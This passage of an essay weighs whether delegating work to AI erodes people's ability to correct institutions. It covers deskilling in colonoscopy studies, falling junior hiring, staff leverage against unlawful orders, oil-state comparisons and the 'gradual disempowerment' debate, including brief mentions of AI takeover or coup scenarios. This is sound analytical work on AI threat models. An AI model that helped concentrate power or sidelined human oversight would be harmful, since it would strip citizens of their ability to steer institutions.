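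Suppose a junior analyst earns 60 a year and does routine work worth 60 to her firm, so her training costs the firm nothing. Then an AI system becomes available that can do the same work for 10. Keeping her now costs the firm an extra 50 a year, or 200 over the four years she needs to become an expert. A competitor could wait until she is trained and hire her with a bonus of 100, half of what her training cost. She could pay for her own training by accepting a salary of 10, but few people can live on that for four years. Lovett acknowledges that some firms will still train people, for instance because competitors can't easily tell which of a firm's staff are good.

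The profession loses expertise because nobody trains the analyst's successor, not because the competitor uses up her skills, so Lovett's comparison to overgrazing doesn't fit well. He concedes much of this when he describes access to the pool as non-rival. The pool is a commons in Hess and Ostrom's broad sense.

### What it takes to check an AI system

Lovett also claims that people can check AI output properly only if they have skill of their own, a dependence he calls the "validation tether". Someone who doesn't know the housing rules can learn to spot a sum that doesn't add up or a letter that contradicts itself, but wouldn't notice that a letter cites a real regulation that doesn't apply to the tenant's case. He argues that people acquire that kind of knowledge by struggling with problems themselves, so AI that removes the struggle also stops people from learning to check its output.

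Lovett cites an experiment in which Vicente and Matute gave people biased recommendations from an AI system. About 81 per cent noticed errors, yet participants kept following the bad advice and repeated its biases after they stopped receiving it. Lovett takes this to show that people noticed something was wrong but lacked the knowledge to say what. They may also have deferred to the machine, as he says elsewhere in the paper, in which case they needed confidence or authority more than training. The experiment does not compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it, so it does not test the most important part of the claim.

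Five factors make a profession vulnerable, according to Lovett. The last column of this table applies them to the imaginary benefits office.

| Factor | A profession is more vulnerable if | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutability | AI can do the tasks beginners learn from | Routine claims are the first to go |
| Regulation | The law does not demand supervised practice | Nobody needs a licence to decide a claim |
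| Safety | Failures are not immediate and catastrophic | A wrong payment can go unnoticed for years |
| Professional associations | No association can enforce training standards | Caseworkers have none |
| Modularity | Employers can split the work into separate tasks | Each claim is a separate file |

The office does badly on all five. Lovett expects software engineering, financial analysis and legal research to be more vulnerable than medicine or engineering, where regulators and visible disasters reduce the risk.

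He calls the depletion of a whole profession "a structural prediction" and notes that most professions show no measurable disruption so far. Cuts to junior jobs from 2023 onwards would cause a shortage of experienced people only between about 2030 and 2045. This delay makes the prediction hard to test, because there would be enough experienced staff today whether he is right or wrong.

Lovett is less careful about individuals. He considers it "empirically established" that people's performance with AI can differ from their ability without it, and says studies find this whenever they test unaided performance after exposure to AI. The colonoscopy research, which is the most direct evidence available, is more mixed.

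### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

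*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The system switched itself on for some days and off for others, so doctors could not choose when to use it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after its arrival to give staff time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

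Before the system arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 47 per cent).

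The study did not randomise patients between the "before" and "after" periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Explanations of this kind are hard to dismiss because the detection rate was also below the original 28.4 per cent on days when the AI system was on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, although that difference could be chance.

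*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If the Polish patients had stayed the same, one would therefore expect the doctors to do at least as well with AI as they had done without it. Either a change in patients or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would explain both falls.

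Other details call for caution. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the fourteen men, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which Budzyń and his co-authors say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. Zhou adds that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

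*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for studies of doctors' skills when AI is absent and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger trial has since pointed the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

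| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower in the last phase, with an interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The two studies used different measures, but as far as they can be compared, this interval excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate, while a loss of 11 to 24 per cent would fit both studies.

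The two trials also tested different conditions. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to the benefits office, whose staff would have to take over on the morning the software fails, without months of practice first.

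The Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss of skill. Its less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which may have hidden any decline. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI system, so they may not have relied on it much.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that unaided detection did not fall after AI was introduced, and that doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The study team included developers of the system, and doctors may improve over three years with or without AI. The editorial's claim that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors is mistaken, because all 19 doctors in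 that study were experienced.

I think choosing a side based on these studies would be overconfident, but the mechanism that Budzyń and colleagues propose is worth noting.

They think that doctors who are used to having help become less motivated and less focused when they work alone. These doctors would lose attention more than understanding, since they would still know what an adenoma looks like but would search less thoroughly. Lost attention might be easier to recover than forgotten knowledge, which would fit the Norwegian result.

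### Help that teaches

Beginners can fail to acquire a skill, just as experienced doctors can lose one. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which Lovett describes, people did a skill-building task better while they had AI, but had no significant advantage when they later worked alone. They had not become worse, but an employer who promoted them based on their assisted work would have overestimated what they could do alone.

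Some forms of assistance do better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six Polish doctors and found that AI in their initial training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The sample is too small to settle much, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training. Lovett also cites work by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians had to engage actively with an AI system instead of just receiving its answer, and their diagnoses became more accurate. The clinicians had the system's help, so this result does not show what they could do alone.

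Lovett accepts that AI can build expertise if people make their own attempt first and then have to question and justify its answers. This weakens the view that people must build skill without AI, but not the view that they must build it through effort. For example, a trainee caseworker could decide a claim from the file, then see the software's decision and explain any difference. That would take nearly as long as deciding the claim without software, so an employer that bought the software to save time has little reason to organise the work this way.

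Skills also don't help if people don't use them. In a survey that Lovett cites, 60 per cent of employees trusted AI output enough not to check it routinely. Some of them could presumably have found mistakes if they had checked.

### Fewer junior jobs

If Lovett is right about professions, junior hiring should fall first where AI can do the most junior work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed data on this. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could help with.

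Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

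Several details fit Lovett's account. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. The three economists' summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that young people have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge one can write down, while experienced people have gained in jobs that rely on knowledge acquired through practice. The housing rules can be written down, but a caseworker acquires her sense that a file looks wrong by applying them for years.

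Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and adjusting for features of the jobs.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
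| All three | −8.0 |

The last two figures are not statistically significant by the usual standard. Jobs that require degrees are often the ones AI can do, so adjusting for education may remove a rival explanation, or it may remove part of AI's effect. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys.

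The main rival explanation for the falling share of juniors among new hires is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI can help with, so an estimate of one effect may include the other unless the study measures both. When the two were estimated together, the link with remote work remained, while the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The juniors' share began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter Forked Lightning. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations, according to Temple University's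 *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work for the adjustment in the table, and most of the gap they had found remained. Part of the disagreement may arise because one team counts young people in jobs and the other mainly looks at who gets hired. AI and remote work could also both contribute to the gap. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke office jobs into separate, well-documented tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, remote work increased what Lovett calls modularity.

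A junior job lost to remote work harms a profession's supply of experts as much as one lost to AI, but the remedy depends on the cause. A rule that reserves some tasks for beginners would do little if firms have stopped hiring them because nobody is in the office to teach them.

Lovett also cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. This is good evidence against large early losses for people who have jobs. It is weaker evidence about training, because a firm can hire fewer beginners without changing its current staff's pay or hours.

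Even if AI explains the whole gap, a smaller intake would shrink a profession slowly. The country with 1,000 skilled claims officers, for example, loses 10 per cent a year and trains 100 new ones. If it trained only 81, it would have about 876 officers after ten years and would eventually settle at 810, which might be enough. The danger is greater if the intake keeps falling, or if the 81 recruits spend their early years approving the software's decisions and never learn to decide claims themselves. Payroll records would still count these recruits as fully employed, which is why Lovett thinks this loss of skill is harder to detect than a fall in numbers.

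### What a count of posts can measure

Shared knowledge is harder to measure than employment. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow may mean only that programmers now do their reasoning elsewhere. Counting posts is also a weak measure because posts differ greatly in how much they add.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 questions a month, of which 900 already have good answers in its archive. If AI answers those 900, posting falls by 90 per cent, but the public loses almost nothing. If AI instead answers only the 100 new ones, posting falls by just 10 per cent, but the archive stops growing. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count the questions that nobody had answered before and check whether the old answers still work as software changes.

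A programmer who solves an unusual problem in a private conversation with an AI system may learn as much as she would have by posting the problem publicly. But the next person with the same problem can't find her solution unless she publishes it or the system's developer learns from the conversation.

Studies of Wikipedia need to count readers and editors separately. An article doesn't get worse when someone gets a fact from an AI system instead of reading it. Knowledge begins to decline when too few people correct and update articles. A fall in readers could eventually leave Wikipedia with too few editors, since people usually read an encyclopaedia before they start editing it, but page views alone can't show whether this has happened.

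### From skill to correction

None of these studies measures whether people can correct an institution. The data are counts of growths in the colonoscopy trials and of jobs in the payroll records. Drawing a conclusion about steering capacity from them requires assuming that people with less skill catch fewer of an institution's mistakes, and that somebody would have acted on the mistakes they missed. The first assumption is uncertain because courts in Arkansas stopped an algorithm that nobody fully understood, and the second because a ministry can ignore an excellent audit.

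Gao and colleagues' study of newspaper closures came closer, because it followed a loss of scrutiny through to what local governments paid to borrow and how many people they employed. A similar study of AI could compare councils that automated benefits decisions early with those that did so late. It would need to record how many wrong decisions each council made, how many anyone noticed and how many the council reversed.

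Counting the mistakes that remain would not be enough to show how well an institution corrects them. Suppose a council used to make 100 wrong decisions a year and reverse 30 of them. With AI, it makes 20 and reverses two. Claimants are much better off, because 18 mistakes stand instead of 70, but the council now corrects only 10 per cent of its mistakes, down from 30 per cent. If a faulty update then brought the number of wrong decisions back to 100, and the council still corrected only 10 per cent, 90 would stand.

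## Can people steer institutions that no longer need them?

Claimants who can prove that their council made 100 wrong decisions still need a way to get those decisions corrected. They can appeal, or vote the councillors out. They may also have less visible leverage if the council depends on them, for example because they work for it or pay taxes to it. Delegation to AI could end that dependence without anyone losing a skill or a right.

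*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control arises because an institution cannot function without people and so has a reason to treat them tolerably well. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to run schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant political rights, even if nobody threatens it. The paper suggests that implicit control may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

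Even dictators need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that had to invest in education, and according to this account, that investment helped make them democracies two generations later.

| What people supply | What they can do with it | What could replace them |
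|---|---|---|
| Work | Strike or resign | AI systems that do the same jobs |
| Taxes | Withhold them, or demand a say in return | Taxes on the profits of AI |
| Policing and military service | Refuse orders or change sides | Automated surveillance and weapons |
| Administration | Apply rules with discretion, or decline to apply them | Automated decisions |

Governments have strong reasons to make these replacements. AI may be cheaper than officials, and a state that refuses to use it may fall behind its rivals. AI systems that work as intended also don't take bribes or build up power of their own. But an automated official that is honest because it obeys would also carry out orders that a person might have refused.

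The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is conceptual. They don't measure whether any state already serves its people less well because of AI.

### How many people have to refuse?

Suppose an office has 1,000 staff who each do an equal share of the work, and it stops functioning if more than 40 per cent of that work goes undone. If it receives an order that many of them find intolerable, 401 refusals will stop the office. Now suppose AI takes over part of the work and the office keeps only the staff it needs for the rest.

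| Work done by AI | Staff left | Refusals needed | Share of staff who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 401 | 40% |
| 20% | 800 | 401 | 50% |
| 40% | 600 | 401 | 67% |
| 50% | 500 | 401 | 80% |
| 59% | 410 | 401 | 98% |
| 60% | 400 | Impossible | – |

As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people are left who could refuse, but stopping the office still takes just as many refusals. Once AI does 60 per cent of the work, the office can carry on even if all 400 remaining staff walk out.

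In practice the staff would lose their leverage sooner, because they never all agree. Suppose half of them would refuse the order. When there are 1,000 staff, the 500 refusals would stop the office. If AI replaced 200 staff and half of the remaining 800 refused, only 40 per cent of the work would be left undone, which isn't enough to stop it. If the office began by replacing people it considered difficult, it could reach that point by replacing 100 of the original 500 refusers, with AI doing a tenth of the work.

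Such a loss gives little warning. In an ordinary year nobody refuses anything, so the office runs as smoothly with 800 staff as with 1,000, and probably more cheaply. A manager can test whether a clerk still finds mistakes, but the only way to test whether she would refuse an unlawful order is to give her one. Researchers could ask staff in surveys, though people may not know what they would do.

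The office's staff may lose leverage even if none of them are replaced. If they still do all the work but an AI system could take over 60 per cent of it by the next morning, a strike would stop the office for only one night. Payroll records would not show this loss.

This leverage is another case of by-product provision, since offices hire clerks to process files and governments tax wages to raise money. Suppose a government gets all its revenue by taxing the workers of 100 equally large employers, and would give in to a tax strike that cost it more than 40 per cent of that revenue. Whenever an employer automates, the government taxes its profits instead. After 59 employers have automated, the workers of the other 41 could still win if they all took part, but after 60, the remaining workers could not. Like the hundred towns, each employer, including the sixtieth, saved on wages and left almost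 all of the loss to others.

In real offices, unlike this one, some people are much harder to do without than others, which can help staff. If AI does half the work and ten engineers keep it running, those ten could stop the office by themselves, at least until someone replaced them. Automation can therefore concentrate leverage among a few people before removing it. The rest of the public would then depend on what those few were willing to do.

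Employees of AI companies are in something like the engineers' position. In a letter of July 2026, some of them asked for tools to pace AI development. A letter is a mild use of staff leverage because it doesn't stop any work. It may persuade because the signatories know the technology, or because their employers fear losing people they need. It can also help staff organise, since someone is more likely to refuse an order if she knows that hundreds of colleagues agree with her. The letter is evidence of what its signatories wanted, but it doesn't establish that any company changed its plans as a result. Their request would carry less weight if AI systems did most of their research.

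### Governments that live on oil

Some governments have relied for decades on income that few of their citizens help to produce. Political scientists call them "rentier states" because much of their revenue is rent, meaning that foreigners pay them far more for oil or other resources than those resources cost to produce. Such a government can keep taxes low, spend generously on its supporters and pay for a large security force. If dependence on citizens makes governments accountable to them, these states should be less democratic than others.

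Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its oil, gas and coal exports as a share of the economy five years earlier. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the year and the country's earlier democracy score. He estimated that a country as reliant on these exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points on this scale.

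The estimated harm was greatest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93. At an average income of $8,000, the drop would be only 0.16. Large discoveries did not seem to make Norway, Britain or the United States less democratic.

Ross also tried to explain the effect of oil. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many people and bring the state little direct income, did not make countries less democratic, which fits the idea that a state's need for people matters. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Taxation may explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it. Ross's measure combines taxes on people with taxes on company profits,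 so it can't show whether a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would behave more like an oil state or an ordinary one.

These results come partly from comparing different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A "fixed effects" model reduces this problem by comparing each country with itself at other times. Ross ran one and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

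Haber and Menaldo built a broader challenge on this in 2011. Using data going back to 1800 and country fixed effects, they found no systematic tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They also traced 53 resource-reliant countries over time and concluded that only eight might have suffered politically from their resources.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the long period hid a change in the relationship between oil and democracy. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or negotiated better contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it.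 The difference remained in models with fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also objected to Haber and Menaldo's reading of the 53 histories. Many oil countries became more democratic, but countries without oil moved further towards democracy in the same period.

That reply did not settle the matter. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, studied 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008 using three measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect, even after 1980. Their method relies on changes within countries, so for one measure they had to drop nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They say that including such countries would have brought the average effect closer to zero. That is true of their calculation, but if oil prevents change, their method will miss its effect in the countries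 where that effect is strongest.

Blanco and colleagues also cite Ahmadov's statistical summary of 29 studies, which found a small negative effect overall, a more negative one in the Middle East and North Africa, and a positive one in Latin America. Smith and Waldner (2021) emphasize regions even more in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They find the harm almost entirely in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and no longer find it once they correct for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a great deal of oil, and they think oil may have helped some new democracies last.

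In another test, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the trend among all 36. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points above that trend. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. This is what one would expect if rulers who lose their independent income have to bargain with their citizens again. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect because other events may have coincided with the peak. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

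Scholars still disagree about how oil income affects governments. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) made the narrower claim that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, report that others think it stabilises whatever government a country already has, and they suspect that the field is further from agreement than it was a decade earlier. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that a huge discovery in Guyana, a recent producer, has not transformed politics there in the way the theory predicts. The evidence gives moderate support to the view that oil income has helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but little to the view that it destroys established democracies.

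### How far AI resembles oil

Both oil and AI can produce a great deal of income with few workers, and a government that receives this income has less need to tax wages. But an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. AI might replace them, so a study of oil states could underestimate the danger from AI.

Another difference points the other way. Oil money often goes straight to the government through a national oil company, while income from AI would mostly go first to private companies, many of them foreign to any given country. That looks more like the oil industry before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross found no strong sign that oil harmed democracy. A government in this position might depend on a few companies as much as it once did on millions of workers, and the companies would then have the leverage the workers had lost.

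Oil also runs out. If the study of the 36 countries is right, citizens regained some influence as their oil ran down. AI systems don't get used up this way, so a population that lost its leverage to AI could not count on getting it back by waiting.

Finally, most of the countries where oil seems to have done harm were not democracies when the money arrived. The oil evidence is mostly reassuring about whether AI would weaken governments that already answer to voters.

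### Can law and elections do the job alone?

Rights can protect people whom an institution doesn't need. Returning officers count people's votes whether or not those people are useful. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their support. When Arkansas cut disabled people's home care, they won in court, although the state did not depend on their labour. Norway's fuel exports equalled about 13 per cent of its economy in 1995, and it remained a democracy.

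In each of these cases, however, the institution still needed many other people. Norway's government relied on Norwegian teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors throughout. Pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so workers have reasons to defend pensions. The court's order in Arkansas took effect because officials carried it out. If a governor had told them to ignore it, her success would have depended on how many obeyed.

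Elections depend on the same support. Suppose a government loses an election and orders an office with 1,000 staff to keep working for it. If the staff do all the work, 401 of them can make the election result count by refusing. If AI does 60 per cent of the work, the office will serve whoever controls the software, even though voters keep all the rights they had before, unless the AI systems themselves refuse unlawful orders, as some people hope well-designed ones would.

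In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a gentler version in which elections continue and representatives approve whatever the AI systems recommend. In the simulations, people's capacity to contest decisions declines past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These timescales follow from the assumptions in the equations and are not evidence of how fast this would happen in a real country.

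Using one institution to make up for losses in another can also backfire. If AI takes people's jobs, an obvious remedy is for the government to tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts leverage from citizens to the government. Workers who pay taxes can threaten together to stop paying, but people who live on government payments have nothing to withhold, and the government can threaten to cut them off. The payments may still be worthwhile because people without wages need an income, but they make recipients more dependent on the law and elections that are supposed to protect them.

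The objection therefore works well against the claim that people lose control of an institution as soon as it stops needing them. Strong courts and competitive elections can probably protect people for a long time while enough of those who enforce the rules remain hard to replace. The objection is much weaker if AI replaces the enforcers too, a situation no oil state has faced.

A legislature could reserve some work for people, especially in the police, the army and the offices that run elections. The threshold example suggests that such a rule would have to be stricter than one might expect. If a law limited AI to half of the work, the office would have 500 staff, and 401 of them would have to refuse to work before it stopped functioning. If only half of the staff would refuse, they could stop the office only if AI did less than 20 per cent of the work. Voters have the best chance of getting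 such a law while the government still needs them.

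## Could delegating to AI increase steering capacity?

When a law reserves work for people, society loses whatever AI would have done better. Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, thinks that loss could be far too great. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, he describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He argues that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what the people it serves want, could be better in every respect. People who handed decisions to it might get more of what they wanted, and in that sense their effective control would grow.

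Davidson thinks many problems with oversight would disappear if everyone had an AI system that actively represented their political interests. The woman who lost a third of her housing support could ask her system to check the decision against the rules, draft an appeal and look for other claimants who received the same letter. She would have more help than when twelve caseworkers read every file.

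He also expects people to have time to react. An AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, but a gradual loss of influence would unfold over years, and people could study it and use AI to respond. This argument is more convincing for losses that people can see, such as falling wages, than for lost leverage, which people may not notice until they try to use it.

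Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if each AI system reliably serves its user at little extra cost. If trustworthy systems were much more expensive, competition would push people towards less trustworthy ones. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes further. It argues that once AI systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, people should hand most high-stakes decisions to those that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result.

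Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, and that power may gather among business executives, officials and owners of capital. He mainly rejects the idea that those people would lose control too. He guesses that, if AI is aligned, that outcome is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But if a few dozen leaders keep control and everyone else loses it, society has still lost most of its steering capacity.

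In the comments, Kulveit asked whom the AI systems would be aligned to. A government's AI might faithfully serve the government as an institution while the people nominally in charge just approved its decisions. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in them. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose power so quietly, since their opponents executed Charles I and overthrew James II.

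### When an audit costs 0.4

Cheap AI could increase oversight even if nobody became more public-spirited. In the hundred-town example, no town would keep a claims officer just because her place in the shared pool was worth 0.5 to it. Suppose a useful audit of the common software is also worth 0.5 to each town and costs 10 when people do it. A town that pays for one loses 9.5, even though the audit is worth 50 to all the towns together.

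If AI cuts the cost of an audit to 0.4, the same town gains 0.1 by auditing, whatever the others do, because the audit costs less than the town's own share of the benefit. The towns can still free-ride, but they no longer have a reason to, so they all audit and each receives 50 for the 0.4 it spends. Including the 9 it nets from using the software, each town ends up with 58.6, more than the 52 it had when every town employed an officer.

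However, an audit is worth only slightly more to a town than it costs. If councils act on just three-quarters of what audits find, an audit's value to each town falls to 0.375, which is less than its cost, so the towns stop auditing.

The example also assumes that the hundredth audit reveals as much as the first. If audits instead overlap as the officers' work did, the nth might be worth 50 ÷ n to all the towns together. One town will still pay 0.4 for the first audit, which is worth 0.5 to it, but nobody will pay for a second, which is worth 0.25 to each town. Yet the towns together should pay for all hundred, because even the last is worth 0.5 to them and costs 0.4. The fall in price has raised the number of audits from none to one, while the number worth having has risen from five to a hundred. Without an agreement, every town would audit only if the cost fell below 0.005.

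If all the towns rented the same AI auditor, one audit might be enough, because the other ninety-nine would repeat it, blind spots included.

### Patrols and alarms

Cheap AI can help both the officials who inspect an institution and the people it has harmed. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes these two routes to oversight. In "police patrols", the United States Congress examines a sample of a government agency's work on its own initiative. "Fire alarms" are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. The paper argues that Congress relied more on fire alarms, and that critics who accused it of neglecting oversight were looking only for police patrols. Legislators have good reason to prefer alarms, because other people do much of the watching and Congress spends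 less time on agencies that nobody is complaining about.

AI could make patrols much more thorough. Suppose a faulty rule affects 30 of 20,000 claims. An auditor who reads 200 files at random has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing any of the 30, and a single odd case might not make her suspicious. An AI system that read every file would see all 30 and might notice what they had in common.

Delegating to AI could also make it easier for people to raise alarms, for example by appealing a decision. Suppose a claimant has lost 300 and has a 30 per cent chance of winning an appeal, so that appealing is worth 90 to her on average. If she needs two days to prepare it and values that time at 200, she won't appeal. If an AI system reduces the work to an hour that she values at 15, she will. As Downs observed, trade associations already watch the regulations that affect them, so this change would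 matter most to people with smaller stakes and no association.

An alarm works only if someone notices that something is wrong, and a claimant may not notice a mistake in a well-written letter. A patrol doesn't rely on the claimant, but whoever runs it can choose what it looks for. A benefits office that owned the only auditing system could switch it off when the results became embarrassing.

Making alarms easier to raise increases steering capacity only to the extent that people can respond to them, and curl's maintainers struggled to keep up even with good reports. An institution could also use AI to respond, but people would then need some way to check the responses.

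### Helping groups agree

People who find a mistake must still agree on what to do about it, which may be harder. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested AI as a mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The group criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and discussion left the groups less divided. The preference is modest, and endorsing a statement is much easier than paying for a claims officer, but AI mediation is cheap enough for groups that could never afford a human mediator.

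AI could also represent people who don't turn up to vote. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. AI delegates learned how absent residents usually voted and voted on their behalf. Influence became more equal, minorities got what they wanted more often, and the results resembled those of a full turnout. It is unclear whether real residents would keep informing themselves if a delegate voted for them, and by Downs's reasoning they already have little reason to do so.

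Experiments with people come closer to testing whether delegation helps a group provide a public good. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game with groups of six. Each player began with 40 units and paid 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all faced a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20, but someone who pays nothing while the others reach the target keeps all 40.

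| Who played | Groups | Share that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| People and agents together | 16 | 68.8% |

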